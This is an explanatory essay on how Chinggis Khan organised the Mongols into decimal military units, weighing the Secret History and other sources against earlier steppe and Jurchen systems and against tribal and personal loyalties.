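# How Chinggis Khan organised his army by tens and tried to replace tribal loyalties

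## What was Mongolia like before 1206, and how do we know?

Chinggis Khan, whom older English books call Genghis Khan, founded the Mongol Empire. Until 1206 he was called Temüjin and was one of several khans fighting over the grasslands of what is now Mongolia. That year a quriltai, an assembly of leading Mongols that chose rulers and planned wars, met at the source of the Onon river and gave him his new title. He had already begun to organise his followers into military units counted in tens. He now extended this system to all the peoples he ruled, chose their commanders, and drew a guard of ten thousand men from the commanders' sons and brothers.

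The units had ten men (in Mongolian an *arban*), a hundred (*ja'un*), a thousand (*mingghan*) or ten thousand (*tümen*). These numbers were partly nominal, and a "thousand" often had fewer than a thousand men. The word "thousand" meant both a regiment and the community of households, with their tents and herds, that supplied, fed and equipped it. Putting a man into a thousand therefore settled where his family camped and whom it obeyed.

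Historians disagree about how the steppe was organised before 1206 and how much Chinggis Khan changed it. In the familiar account, it was divided among tribes, each made up of people who claimed a common ancestor and followed the head of the senior family. On this view, Chinggis Khan carried out a social revolution by dissolving the tribes and spreading their members across new army units, which replaced loyalty to kin with loyalty to himself. Some historians doubt that such tribes existed and think that noble houses or hereditary commanders ruled mixed populations. Others accept the tribes but question how thoroughly he broke them up.

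### The powers on the plateau about 1200

The strongest ruler was Toghril, khan of the Kereyid, who held the centre of the country around the Tuul river. His family were Christians of the eastern, "Nestorian" tradition; his grandfather's name, Marghuz, is a form of Mark. Most histories call Toghril the Ong Khan, from the Chinese title *wang*, "king". The Naiman, under Tayang Khan, lived to his west, towards the Altai mountains. The Merkit lived to the north, along the Selenga and the lower Orkhon, and the Tatars to the east, nearest the Chinese frontier.

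The Mongols proper were a smaller people at the headwaters of the Onon, Kherlen and Tuul. They had their own khans earlier in the twelfth century, including Qabul and his son Qutula, but split among rival princes after Qutula's death. Temüjin was Qabul's great-grandson, but Qutula's son Altan had the better claim to the khanship.

The Jin state, south of the Gobi desert, was ruled by the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who had destroyed the Liao empire of the Kitans in 1125 and then conquered north China. The Liao had governed much of eastern Mongolia directly. The Jin preferred to keep the plateau weak by handing out titles and backing one people against another. Rashid al-Din, a Persian historian writing about 1300, relates that a Tatar ruler captured Toghril's grandfather and sent him to the Jurchen king, who had him nailed to a wooden donkey. The annals of the Liao record what is probably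 the same capture under the year 1100, before the Jin dynasty existed, and name the Kitans as the executioners. If so, the grievance outlasted the Liao, and by Rashid al-Din's time the Jurchen were blamed for it.

### Temüjin's life in outline

The dates before the 1190s are estimates.

- **About 1162.** Temüjin's birth. Modern guesses run from 1155 to 1167.
- **About 1171.** Tatars poisoned his father Yesügei, a Mongol chief. Yesügei's followers deserted the family, and his widow Ö'elün brought up the children in poverty.
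- **About 1180.** Merkit raiders carried off Temüjin's wife Börte. He recovered her with the help of Toghril, who had been his father's *anda* (a friend bound by an oath between equals), and of Jamuqa, his own *anda*.
- **About 1189.** Altan and a few other Mongol princes elected Temüjin khan of the Mongols. Jamuqa became his rival.
- **1195–96.** Temüjin and Toghril joined a Jin campaign against the Tatars. In 1202 Temüjin finished the Tatars off.
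- **1203.** In spring Toghril turned on him and beat him at Qalaqaljit Elet. Temüjin got away with 2,600 men, and at a place called Baljuna he and his remaining companions swore to share whatever came. In autumn he surprised the Kereyid camp by night, won after three days of fighting and took over their kingdom.
- **1204.** He defeated the Naiman, and Tayang Khan died. Jamuqa's own men later seized him and handed him over to Temüjin, who executed them for it and then Jamuqa.
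- **1206.** The quriltai on the Onon made him Chinggis Khan.
- **1211–1227.** He attacked the Jin, then the empire of the Khwarazm Shah in Central Asia, and died in August 1227 while at war with the Tangut state of Xi Xia in north-west China.

### Why followers and allies came and went

A herding household's wealth was in its animals, so it could move. If its lord died or could no longer keep raiders off, the family could load its tent on a cart and drive its herd to another lord's camp. The new lord had good reason to take the family in, since he needed herders and riders more than he needed any one stretch of grass. Mongols called the people subject to a ruler his *ulus*, and the same word came to mean his state. When Altan and his cousin Quchar plotted against Temüjin, they proposed to take away his *ulus* and asked what he could do without one. A warrior could also leave home on his own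 to become a lord's *nökör*, or sworn companion.

The steppe still had rules. Allies swore oaths, agreed on meeting places and sent envoys with formal complaints when a partner let them down, but no one above them could enforce the terms. On the campaign to recover Börte, Toghril reached the meeting place three days late. Jamuqa drew up his men in battle order, reminded Toghril that they had agreed to expel latecomers, and obliged the far more senior ruler to let him name the penalty.

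The alliance that beat Temüjin in 1203 broke up in much the same way. Altan wanted the Mongol khanship back. Toghril's son Senggüm wanted to be sure of succeeding his father, who had lately talked of making Temüjin his elder son. Jamuqa seems to have wanted the Kereyid throne himself. After his defeat, Temüjin sent each of them a message. He accused Toghril of breaking their treaty to meet face to face before believing any slander, taunted Jamuqa with wanting to drink from Toghril's cup, and told Altan and Quchar to let nobody settle at the head of the three rivers, the Mongol heartland. The messages may or may not have weakened the alliance. Rashid al-Din writes that within months Jamuqa, Altan and Quchar were planning a surprise attack on Toghril, but Toghril struck first and they fled to the Naiman. Their departure made Toghril a much easier target for Temüjin.

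Temüjin lost most of his people in a single battle, and within half a year he had won back more than he had lost. That experience gave him an obvious reason to want followers who could not leave.

### One book behind most of the story

The vivid details of the 1203 quarrels come from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, the only long Mongol account of Chinggis Khan's life. Its author is unknown. The work mixes genealogy, chronicle and verse. It opens with a blue-grey wolf and a fallow doe settling at the source of the Onon, and closes in the reign of Chinggis Khan's son Ögedei. Medievalists.net reprints the opening lines in its introduction to the chronicle, *The Secret History of the Mongols* (2025). The fullest text survives because Chinese scholars of the early Ming dynasty spelled out the Mongolian in Chinese characters and added a translation. Historians cite the work by paragraph number.

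The last paragraph of the *Secret History*, §282, dates its completion to the seventh month of a year of the mouse, while a great assembly was meeting on the Kherlen river. Mouse years come every twelve years, so the candidates are 1228, 1240, 1252 and 1264. Igor de Rachewiltz, whose English translation is the one most scholars use, holds to 1228, when Mongol leaders gathered before Ögedei's enthronement in 1229. He therefore has to suppose that editors later added the chapter on Ögedei and reworked much else. Atwood (2007), in *The Date of the 'Secret History of the Mongols' Reconsidered*, argues for 1252, the year after Möngke took the throne and power passed from Ögedei's descendants to those of Tolui, Chinggis Khan's youngest son by Börte.

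If the Secret History dates from 1228, people who could have attended the quriltai of 1206 wrote the first version, but an editor as late as the 1260s may have written any particular line. If it dates from 1252, one writer composed the whole book 46 years after the quriltai, with a political case to make. This later account would be further from the events, but its slant would be consistent, so a reader could learn to allow for it.

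Some of the Secret History's passages on 1206 seem to include later events. In §203 Chinggis Khan makes Shigi Qutuqu, a foundling brought up in his family, chief judge over the empire. Every other source dates that appointment to 1234–35, and by the book's own account Shigi Qutuqu was a small child when Temüjin's men found him during the campaign of 1195–96. In §206 the commander Muqali receives the title "Prince of State", which other records date to 1217 or 1218 and connect with his post as viceroy in north China. Similarly, §§198–199 place the general Sübe'etei's pursuit of the Merkit in 1205, but it happened in 1217. A writer in 1228 is unlikely to have made such mistakes, with many of the men concerned at the same assembly. When the book dates a post or honour in the decimal army to 1206, it may therefore have been granted years later.

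The case for 1252 is weaker than the case against an untouched text of 1228. No chronicler mentions a great assembly in 1252. Atwood infers one from the orders Möngke issued in the seventh month of that year, sending his brothers Qubilai and Hüle'ü to conquer Yunnan and the Middle East. One sentence in §274 also refers to a Korean campaign of 1258, so to keep his date Atwood has to suppose that a copyist put it there. He objects when de Rachewiltz relies on this kind of tampering, although de Rachewiltz has to suppose it for a whole chapter rather than one sentence. The 1228 date has a similar difficulty, since only one line in one Chinese chronicle records the assembly of that year.

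The book's author is unknown, but his sympathies are fairly plain. He passes on discreditable stories about Ögedei, his brothers Jochi and Cha'adai, and several of their sons, but none about Tolui or Möngke. He builds up Shigi Qutuqu and says almost nothing about Muqali's conquests in China. He also records that Chinggis Khan was afraid of dogs as a boy and murdered his half-brother Begter, so he was not simply a flatterer.

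The *Secret History* leaves out the Baljuna oath of 1203. Atwood counts fifteen known men who swore it, and the book names only five of them anywhere. The fifteen include two Muslims, a Turkic Christian, two Kitan Buddhists, three men from other peoples of the plateau and five low-born Mongols. Only two were Mongols of standing, and one of those was Temüjin's brother Qasar. A reader who had only the *Secret History* would think the following with which Temüjin rebuilt his power was more Mongol than it was.

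### The other witnesses

For the early years, the other chronicles mostly do not confirm the story independently. Atwood judges that almost everything known about Chinggis Khan before about 1210 comes, directly or at one remove, from the *Secret History*. Under Qubilai, who reigned from 1260 to 1294, court historians wrote a drier chronicle in Mongolian that drew heavily on the older book. The original is lost, but it survives in a Chinese translation, the *Shengwu qinzheng lu* ("record of the holy warrior's campaigns"), and in the Persian paraphrase that Rashid al-Din used for his life of Chinggis Khan. When these two works agree with the *Secret History* about 1203 or 1206, all three may therefore rest on a single source. The later two deserve attention where they correct a date, because Qubilai's historians had better records, especially for the wars in China, although they also removed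 all the embarrassing stories about the ruling family.

Rashid al-Din was a minister of the Mongol rulers of Iran, who were descended from Tolui through Hüle'ü. He had Mongol informants and written material that is now lost, and he took far more interest in the separate peoples of the steppe than the *Secret History*'s author did. He was also careful not to offend his masters. The *Secret History* includes an open quarrel over whether Jochi, born after Börte's captivity, was a Merkit's son. Rashid al-Din instead gives an improbable account in which the Merkit politely escort Börte, already pregnant, to Toghril's court, and the sentence where he denies the rumour has blanks in place of the key words.

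Juvaini, another Persian in Mongol service, wrote his *History of the World Conqueror* in the 1250s under Möngke, so he too was writing under Tolui's family. He is a strong source for the invasion of Central Asia and the successions of the 1240s and 1250s, but a distant one for events in Mongolia before his birth. The *Yuan shi*, the official Chinese history of the dynasty, dates from the beginning of the Ming, more than 160 years after the quriltai. It preserves older biographies of commanders, which are valuable for their careers and for the Baljuna oath but often exaggerate their subjects' deeds, as happened with Muqali, whose family stood high at Qubilai's court.

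The remaining accounts come from foreigners who saw the army themselves. Zhao Gong, an official of the Song state in south China, visited the Mongols in north China in 1221, while Chinggis Khan was still alive. He writes that the leaders decided on a campaign in the third or fourth month, feasted and chose the target together on the fifth day of the fifth month, went home to fatten their herds over the summer, and assembled at Yanjing, now Beijing, in the eighth month. Two more Song envoys, Peng Daya and Xu Ting, followed in the 1230s. They noted that the khan made the military decisions and then discussed them with relatives on both his father's and his mother's side, which complicates any claim that Chinggis had removed kinship from politics.

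John of Plano Carpini, a Franciscan friar whom the pope sent to the Mongols, reached the court in 1246 and wrote an account of his journey for Europeans who expected another invasion. He looked closely at how the army worked and at who had influence at court. He ranked Tolui's widow the most renowned woman among the Mongols after the emperor's mother, four years before her son took the throne. The envoys had no need to flatter the Mongol dynasty, and they did not depend on the *Secret History*. But the earliest of them, Zhao Gong, arrived fifteen years after the 1206 quriltai and saw only the Mongols in China. The envoys' accounts are good evidence for how the army worked, but they knew about the society that came before it only from what their hosts chose to tell them.

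## Did Chinggis Khan invent the decimal army?

Chinggis Khan did not invent the decimal army. Steppe rulers had commanders of ten, a hundred and a thousand men some fourteen centuries before 1206, and the Jurchen had them in his own lifetime. The idea may have had no single inventor, since round numbers are convenient for anyone who has to count riders and pass orders down to them. States that used the system differed in who chose the officers and which peoples had to belong to it.

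### The Xiongnu and the whistling arrow

The Xiongnu were herders who dominated Mongolia from about 200 BC, and theirs is the first steppe empire there that we know from written records. The Chinese court historian Sima Qian wrote about them in *Records of the Grand Historian* around 100 BC, when the Han dynasty he served had been fighting them for a generation.

The *匈奴列傳* ("Account of the Xiongnu"), available on the Chinese Text Project, describes twenty-four great chiefs under the ruler, or *chanyu*. The greater chiefs led ten thousand horsemen and the lesser ones a few thousand, but all of them held the title "ten thousand horsemen". Each had his own pasture and appointed his own leaders of thousands, hundreds and tens. The high offices were hereditary, and three noble families ranked above the rest. The chanyu's army therefore had decimal ranks, but the chiefs appointed most of its officers.

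Every autumn, when the horses were fat, the chiefs met and counted their people and animals, but the totals that reached Sima are less reliable than this suggests. He gives the Xiongnu more than 300,000 archers at one point and 400,000 picked horsemen at another, while twenty-four chiefs with ten thousand men each would have supplied only 240,000. The larger figure is for 200 BC, when the Xiongnu surrounded the Han emperor at Baideng, with all the white horses on the west side, the black on the north and the chestnut on the south. This picture is too neat to be much use as evidence of how the army formed up, though herders could perhaps have sorted their mounts by colour.

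Sima's best-known story concerns the chanyu Modu, whose name some translators spell Maodun. Modu's father Touman wanted a younger son to succeed him, so he sent Modu as a hostage to a rival people, the Yuezhi, and then attacked them. Modu escaped home on a stolen horse, and his father was impressed and gave him ten thousand horsemen. Modu had arrows made that whistled in flight, and he told his men that anyone who failed to shoot where his arrow went would die. He tested them by shooting at game, then at his own favourite horse, then at his favourite wife, and each time he beheaded the men who held back. When he shot at his father's best horse, all his men shot too. On a later hunt he shot at his father, and his men followed and killed him. Modu then killed his stepmother, his half-brother and the officers who would not obey him, and in 209 BC he became chanyu.

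Sima wrote this a century after the event, and the progression from horse to wife to father reads like a story improved in the retelling. If there is truth in it, Modu used terror to make men obey their commander ahead of their ruler. Temüjin wanted obedience as complete as that, but he taught his men not to turn on their lord. When Jamuqa's men handed Jamuqa over to him, he had them executed.

In ordinary fighting the Xiongnu were hard to hold together. Sima reports that warriors kept their plunder and enslaved their prisoners, so each man fought for his own profit, and that a beaten army scattered. According to an essay in the teaching journal Education About Asia, the chiefs had less control over their tribes than the Chinese state had over its subjects, and could not stop raids across the border. In 1202 Temüjin forbade his men to stop for booty before the enemy had broken, and when Altan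 and Quchar disobeyed, he took their plunder away (§153). Ranks of ten and a hundred had existed for centuries by then, but had not produced that sort of discipline by themselves.

### Türks, Uighurs and Kitans

The Türks, who ruled the plateau from the middle of the sixth century, and the Uighurs, who replaced them in 744, went on using decimal units. The Mongolian word *tümen* is the same as Old Turkic *tümän*, which the Turkologist Gerard Clauson thought was a loan from Tocharian, a language of the oasis towns in what is now Xinjiang. In an inscription of the 750s, an Uighur khan listed commanders of a thousand and of five thousand among his officers. Not every "ten" in these centuries was a regiment, though. In the 630s a khan of the Western Türks divided his subjects into ten parts and gave the head of each an arrow. Chinese writers called them the Ten Arrows, but they were whole peoples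 of different sizes.

The Kitans came closer to what Chinggis Khan did. Their Liao dynasty, which began in 907, held a strip of north China as well as its lands in Mongolia. Each Liao emperor had a personal camp, or *ordo*, whose attached households supplied his guard. When he died, the *ordo* continued and his successor set up another. One tenth-century emperor's *ordo* included troops from the Zubu, the Kitan name for the people from whom the Kereyid kingdom seems to have grown. So men from the centre of the plateau were serving in an imperial guard more than two hundred years before Temüjin had one.

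Liao officials also sorted the herders they governed into fifty-four divisions. Chinese sources call these *bu*, which translators usually render as "tribe", but the government made them. It split large groups, abolished others, and put together new ones from small fragments or even individuals. Once, each of the eight old Kitan groups gave up twenty households to form a special garrison, which grew until it counted as a division itself. The dynasty's founder created eighteen divisions, seven of which mixed Kitans with other peoples.

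It is less clear how decimal the Kitan army was. Its smallest subdivision seems to have been a "hundred". The dynasty's official history also describes a battle order with ten squadrons to a column and ten columns to each side of the enemy, but the squadrons themselves varied from 500 to 700 riders.

A commander called a *senggüm* ran each Liao division with a deputy called a *lingqu*, and both titles outlived the dynasty in Mongolia. Toghril's heir appears in the histories under his title, Senggüm. Two of Temüjin's kinsmen from several generations back were Charaqai Lingqu and his son Senggüm Bilge (§47). Some historians go further and trace the "tribes" of 1200 to Liao divisions.

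### The Jurchen thousand and its decline

The Jurchen unit of a thousand was the *meng'an*, or *minggan* in their own language, which is almost the same as the Mongolian word. The unit below it, the *mouke*, counted as a hundred, although the word may first have meant a kin group or a hunting band. According to the official history of their Jin dynasty, a chief in the early days took one title or the other on campaign depending on how many men he brought.

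Aguda, the chief who rebelled against the Liao in 1114 and founded the Jin, set a *mouke* at three hundred households and a *meng'an* at ten *mouke*, so a *meng'an*, or "thousand", had three thousand households. Modern reference works tend to take the names literally. BabelStone (2013), a website on old scripts, explains a *mouke* as a hundred households, and the online dictionary entry Chinese Notes' *猛安* puts a *meng'an* at roughly a thousand people. Most likely, the names referred to numbers of soldiers, while Aguda's rule set the number of households that supplied them, at about three households to a soldier.

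These units were communities as well as regiments. A *mouke* had its own slaves and livestock, and its members did not have to be related. A horseman rode to war with an armour-bearer, often a relative, and the two had four horses. After the conquest of north China, the court settled many units there to control it. BabelStone lists the units by circuit, or province. One of the thousands was named after the Yalan river, and others belonged to Daming, a city on the north China plain.

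A census of 1183 found 202 *meng'an* and 1,878 *mouke*, with about 616,000 households, after the emperor Shizong had ordered the units back to their proper size. That is an average of roughly 3,050 households to a thousand and 328 to a hundred, very close to what Aguda had set seventy years earlier.

Its membership had narrowed by then. Aguda and his first successors took in Kitans, Chinese and Bohai (a people of southern Manchuria) and gave them their own thousands. In 1140 the court discharged the Chinese and the Bohai. In 1163, after a Kitan rebellion, it broke up the Kitan units, though it later spared those that had stayed loyal. Command was hereditary, and some princes had turned their thousands into private armies that could challenge the throne. The emperor known as Prince Hailing, who reigned from 1150 to 1161, ended this by having many people killed.

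The Jurchen soldiers who had settled among Chinese farmers increasingly rented out their land and lived on the rent, and their units declined. The units collapsed after Chinggis Khan invaded in 1211. About 1216 a Jin censor, Chen Gui, complained that a *mouke* now had twenty-five men, of whom eighteen could fight, not counting cooks and standard-bearers, and that the commander of a "thousand", which had four *mouke*, led fewer than a hundred soldiers. The court came to rely on a new force of foreign deserters and escaped captives, including Uighurs and Naiman, and paid them three times the ordinary rate.

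### What Temüjin could have copied

No chronicler records where Temüjin got the decimal system, but he had several chances to see one. After the campaign of 1195–96 against the Tatars, the Jin commander gave Toghril the title *wang* and gave Temüjin a much smaller one, *ja'ut quri* (§134), which probably means something like "commander of hundreds". This title placed him, at least nominally, near the bottom of a decimal hierarchy. The men who swore the Baljuna oath with him in 1203 included two Kitan brothers, Yelü Ahai and Yelü Tuhua, who had come over from the Jin and would have known how its army worked.

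The Kereyid were nearer still. Before the battle of Qalaqaljit Elet, the *Secret History* has Toghril explain his order of attack to Jamuqa (§170). The Jirgin warriors were to charge first, then Achiq Shirun with the "ten thousand Tübegen", then the "many Dongqayid", then the thousand men of Toghril's own bodyguard, and finally the main army. The book calls this bodyguard *turqa'ut*, the word it later uses for Chinggis Khan's day guard. The ten thousand are more doubtful. Like "many" for the Dongqayid, "ten thousand" may just mean that the Tübegen were numerous. In any case, an author writing decades after 1206 could have described the Kereyid army in terms that suited the Mongol one.

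The timing fits a Kereyid model fairly well. After the defeat at Qalaqaljit Elet, Temüjin simply split his remaining men in half, sending 1,300 down each bank of the Khalkha river (§175). The *Secret History* first shows him sorting his whole army into thousands, hundreds and tens in 1204, on the eve of the Naiman campaign. He might have been planning the change for years, but by then his enlarged army had come largely from Toghril, and some of its officers had led similar units before.

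### Thirteen camps

Temüjin's earlier army was organised by camps rather than by tens. Around 1190, soon after Temüjin became khan of the Mongols, Jamuqa attacked him with thirteen allied peoples, and Temüjin met him with thirteen *küriyen* (§129). A *küriyen* was a herders' camp protected by a ring of wagons, and by extension the people who camped and fought together. Rashid al-Din lists who was in them. Temüjin's mother had the first camp and Temüjin the second, and most of the rest belonged to princes who were his relatives, each with his own following. In the *Secret History*, the battle went badly for Temüjin, and he had to take refuge in a gorge.

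The book gives each side 30,000 men. From that figure, Smith's *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* estimates that the camps and the allied peoples averaged 2,300 men each, with some much larger than others, and "all awkward to array in order of battle". (Smith gives the camps to Jamuqa and the peoples to Temüjin, the reverse of §129, but the average is the same.) The total is hard to believe, because two rivals with thirteen groups and 30,000 men each look like a storyteller's symmetry, and a dozen years later Temüjin had 2,600 men left after one bad day. If the real armies were a third of the size, the average camp had fewer than eight hundred fighters. Smith's argument depends not on the average but on the camps being unequal, which they must have been, since each was as large as its lord's following.

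A khan who wants five thousand men on his left can name five commanders if his army is organised in regiments of a thousand. If it is organised in camps, he has to know how many men each lord has brought this season, and probably no combination will add up to five thousand. He can split a camp, but then part of it fights away from its lord, who may be the khan's cousin and may object. Smith adds that standard units with permanent commanders were easier to administer and train. He suspects that Temüjin's followers had differed a good deal in skill, because in the *Secret History* Jamuqa singles out two groups, the Uru'ud and the Mangqud, as the ones Toghril should worry about (§170).

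Smith also tries to show how a hundred fought. He thinks it formed five lines, one behind another, four of unarmoured archers and one of armoured lancers. Each line had two tens and an officer at either end, making 22 riders abreast. If each pony and its rider's knees took up three feet, with five feet between neighbours, the line was 57 yards wide. The hundred halted about 200 yards from the enemy and the front line galloped forward, followed ten seconds later by the next. Each man shot once, at forty to fifty yards, and then the line turned right into single file to clear the way for the archers behind and rode back to the rear.

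No Mongol manual describes this drill, so Smith reconstructs it from the training of the Mamluks (the slave soldiers who ruled Egypt), from remarks by Marco Polo and Plano Carpini, and from trying the turn himself on a horse. The exact distances are guesses, but any similar drill needs lines of the same width, leaving at fixed intervals, and men who know in advance which line they belong to. A camp that turned up with 340 riders one year and 500 the next could not have practised it.

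Equal units also had a political use. In Smith's example, Temüjin either put a chief with 2,300 men in command of a single thousand, so that he lost more than half his following, or promoted him to command ten thousand. The promotion gave him a grander title, but only two of his ten regiments were his own people. The other eight belonged to other former chiefs, so most of the men under him had no particular reason to follow him against the khan.

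### What was new in 1206

The size of Chinggis Khan's decimal army was not new. The *Secret History* counts ninety-five units called thousands in 1206 (§202). A generation earlier, the Jin had more than twice as many units of that name, each with about three thousand households, while a Mongol thousand nominally had one thousand. Hereditary command was not new either, and Chinggis Khan kept it although it had caused the Jin court a great deal of trouble.

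Chinggis Khan has a stronger claim to originality in the range of peoples he made part of the system. The Liao had fixed divisions for the herders they governed directly, but for much of the period the Zubu in central Mongolia remained a subordinate kingdom under their own ruler. The Jin system ended up being mainly for Jurchen. Chinggis Khan put his own Mongols into thousands along with the Kereyid, the Naiman and the other peoples he had beaten. The exception was the "people of the forest" to the north, whom he had yet to conquer and whom the *Secret History* leaves out of its ninety-five thousands.

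Chinggis Khan also named the commanders of thousands himself, whereas under the chanyu each Xiongnu chief of ten thousand chose his own. Juvaini writes that a man who left his unit for another faced execution. It is hard to say how new this rule was, since we know the Xiongnu rules only from Chinese outsiders and the Kereyid rules hardly at all.

Kitan emperors had also broken up and mixed herding peoples by decree, but they had a bureaucracy to carry this out and farmers' taxes to pay for it. Chinggis Khan had neither in 1206, only three years after he fled from Qalaqaljit Elet. He may simply have worked very quickly. Or Toghril may already have done part of the work among the Kereyid, in which case the *Secret History* would be very unlikely to credit him, because it sets out to justify Chinggis Khan, who took his kingdom.

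## Why would a warrior follow a lord rather than his relatives?

A man's relatives could lend him animals and help him in a feud. A successful war leader could also give him plunder, rank and protection from other war leaders, so some men left their kin to become a lord's follower, or *nökör*. They joined by choice and could leave. May writes in *Jamuqa and the Education of Chinggis Khan* that they changed lords for better terms, such as a fairer share of booty, a higher rank or the chance of more power. Chiefs' sons became followers too. May counts Temüjin as a *nökör* of Toghril, the Kereyid khan, from 1182–83, when Temüjin gave him a sable coat. Toghril had little to gain, and probably accepted Temüjin out of respect for Temüjin's dead father.

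The bond between *anda* was different, because neither man took orders from the other. Temüjin and Jamuqa became *anda* as boys, when they exchanged first knucklebones, which Mongol children used as game pieces, and later arrows. They renewed the oath after the Merkit campaign, gave each other captured belts and horses, and slept under one blanket (§§116–117). May points out that Jamuqa's gifts had belonged to the leading Merkit chief and Temüjin's to a lesser one, which suggests the two friends were not quite equals. They camped together for a year and a half and then parted as rivals.

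### Bo'orchu and Jelme

Temüjin met Bo'orchu while chasing thieves who had stolen eight horses, nearly all that his family owned (§90). Bo'orchu was milking mares and had seen the thieves go by. He lent Temüjin a fresh mount, left his milk pails in the grass and rode along without telling his father. When they had recovered the horses, Temüjin offered him some. Bo'orchu refused, saying that he had come to help a friend in trouble and that his father was rich. The father, Naqu Bayan, scolded his son, wept, and told the two never to abandon each other. After his marriage Temüjin sent for Bo'orchu, who again left home without telling his father (§95).

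Jelme had less say in whom he followed. His father, an old man with a smith's bellows on his back, brought him to Temüjin as a servant, to saddle his horse and open his door (§97). The father said he had promised Jelme to Temüjin when Temüjin was born, but had kept the boy at home because he was too small. In 1201, when Temüjin was badly wounded in the neck, Jelme sucked the blood from the wound, then crept almost naked into the enemy camp to find him something to drink (§145). He explained afterwards that, if caught, he would have claimed to be a deserter whom Temüjin's men had stripped.

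May doubts that Temüjin was as poor as these stories make him. Bo'orchu came from a noble and wealthy family, so he probably brought followers of his own. Jelme's father is unlikely to have kept an old promise, made without witnesses, to a boy who had nothing. May concludes that Temüjin already led a modest following, perhaps a few hundred people. The argument about Bo'orchu is plausible, although the *Secret History* mentions no such followers. The argument about Jelme is weaker, since his father may have thought that he owed the debt.

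Bo'orchu and Jelme did not cut themselves off from their families for good, and a lord who won one companion could later win that companion's relatives. When Temüjin left Jamuqa, Bo'orchu's younger brother Ögölen came over to him, as did Sübe'etei and another younger kinsman of Jelme (§120). Bo'orchu had earlier called himself an only son, so either someone has tidied up the story of the stolen horses or "brother" here means cousin.

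In return for his service a *nökör* expected gifts, a share of what the lord won and, if the lord did well, a position. Some asked for a position in advance. Qorchi of the Ba'arin, a people related to Jamuqa's, told Temüjin of a vision in which a cow butted Jamuqa and an ox bellowed that Temüjin would be master of the nation, and asked what he would get for the good news. Temüjin promised him command of ten thousand men, and Qorchi asked for thirty beautiful wives as well (§121). When Temüjin became khan of the Mongols, he set Bo'orchu and Jelme over the rest of his household because they had been with him when he had no companion but his shadow (§125).

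Some of Temüjin's best men served him on harsher terms. After he defeated the Jürkin, one of their hereditary servants gave Temüjin his sons, including Muqali, and told him to cut their heel tendons if they ever left his door (§137). The *Secret History* honours Muqali and Bo'orchu alike, but Muqali's father had given up his son's freedom to leave, which defined a *nökör*.

### Relatives who would not obey

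When Yesügei died, the Tayichi'ud, a related branch of the Mongols, moved off and left behind his widow, Ö'elün, and his children. Jones (2023), in *Mongol loyalty networks*, doubts that the Tayichi'ud had any duty to stay. They had their own line of khans, through an earlier ruler, Ambaqai. Yesügei had held the title *ba'atur*, "the brave", and none of the chroniclers tries hard to present him as a khan. His heir was nine years old, or thirteen in Rashid al-Din's account. The remaining loyalty went to Ö'elün, who took up her husband's standard and brought back half of the deserters.

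The cousins who made Temüjin khan about 1189 also had reason to think he owed them something. Sacha Beki and Taichu led the Jürkin, the senior descendants of Qabul Khan. Altan was the son of the last khan, and Quchar the son of Yesügei's older brother. All four outranked Temüjin, and Jones and May suspect they chose him because they hoped to control him. At his election Altan, Quchar and Sacha Beki swore to bring him the best captured women and horses and to drive game towards him in the hunt. If they disobeyed him in war, he was to separate them from their wives and goods and throw their heads on the ground (§123). May calls such oaths contracts, despite their exaggerated language.

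The Jürkin were the first to break their oath to Temüjin. At a feast, his steward poured drink in an order that offended one of the senior Jürkin ladies, and in the brawl that followed a Jürkin champion cut Temüjin's half-brother Belgütei on the shoulder. When Temüjin summoned them to fight the Tatars in 1195–96, he waited six days, but they did not come. While he was away they raided his base camp, killed ten people and stripped the clothes from fifty others (§136). He hunted them down and reminded their leaders, Sacha Beki and Taichu, of the oath. In the *Secret History* both men admit that they broke it and offer their necks. The confession is open to doubt, because it suits Temüjin very well and only the winning side recorded it.

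Altan and Quchar fell out with Temüjin over plunder. Before fighting the Tatars in 1202, he gave two orders (§153). Nobody was to stop for booty during the fighting, because they would share it all out after they had won. If the enemy drove them back, they were to return to where the attack had started, on pain of death. Altan, Quchar and Temüjin's uncle Daritai stopped to take booty anyway, so Temüjin sent Jebe and another commander to seize the herds and goods the three had collected.

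The rule made military sense because men who stopped to load carts could not pursue the enemy. It also shifted the power to reward followers from the princes to the khan. A prince who kept what his men had taken could pay his followers out of it, as lords on the steppe presumably always had. If all the booty went into a common stock, the followers looked to the khan instead. Altan, a khan's son, may have resented losing that power more than losing some Tatar cattle. May notes that Temüjin was only enforcing the penalty the princes had named themselves, at least the part about their goods. Within a year they had joined Toghril against him. According to Rashid al-Din, Temüjin eventually executed both, and he later reminded his sons Jochi and Cha'adai of what happened to two men who broke their word (§255).

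Daritai had also gone over to the Kereyid, and Chinggis Khan wanted to get rid of him. Bo'orchu, Muqali and Shigi Qutuqu, none of them blood relatives of Chinggis, argued that destroying his father's last brother would be like putting out his own hearth fire (§242), and Daritai survived.

### How a whole group changed lords

Most people could not ride off alone as Bo'orchu did. Rashid al-Din and the *Yuan shi* describe how the Je'üriyet, subjects of the Tayichi'ud, went over to Temüjin as a group in the late twelfth century. Jones treats the episode as almost a textbook case because the chroniclers give so many of their motives.

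The Je'üriyet first moved their tents closer to Temüjin. In Rashid al-Din's version they were afraid of him, because he had just boiled seventy enemies in cauldrons. In the *Secret History*, Jamuqa does the boiling, and his followers leave him in disgust. The Je'üriyet then joined one of Temüjin's hunts, and he gave them more than their share of the game, along with kettles and fodder. They complained that the Tayichi'ud took their horses and robbed them of food, while Temüjin promised them plunder. They also argued that Temüjin kept to a "just measure" with his people and the Tayichi'ud did not.

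One of them, Maqui Yadana, objected. He did not think the Tayichi'ud had done enough wrong to justify deserting men who were elder and younger brothers to them. He persuaded nobody, and the Je'üriyet left. They later deserted Temüjin too, but then came back to him. They may not have cared as much for just measure as they claimed, but they evidently thought they needed a better reason than kettles for leaving a lord.

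### The oath at Baljuna

The best-known story of loyalty among Temüjin's companions is set at Baljuna, a lake or river where he took refuge after his defeat in 1203. The *Yuan shi* tells it in the biography of Ja'far Khoja, a Muslim. Nineteen men were with Temüjin, and their food had run out. His brother Qasar shot a wild horse, and they cooked it in its own hide and drank the muddy water. Temüjin raised his hands to heaven and promised to share the bitter and the sweet with them if he achieved his great work, and to become like the water if he broke his word. They all wept. In this story the lord makes a promise to his followers, whereas in 1189 the princes swore to him.

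There are good reasons to doubt the story that nineteen men swore an oath with Temüjin at Baljuna. The *Secret History* places him there and describes Qasar finding him after a hungry search, but it doesn't mention an oath (§§182–183). Temüjin had 2,600 men at his last count before he arrived, so the figure of nineteen needs explaining. The names of those said to have sworn the oath come mostly from Chinese biographies written long afterwards. Families gained standing from having an ancestor who "drank the water of Baljuna", so such a list would tend to grow.

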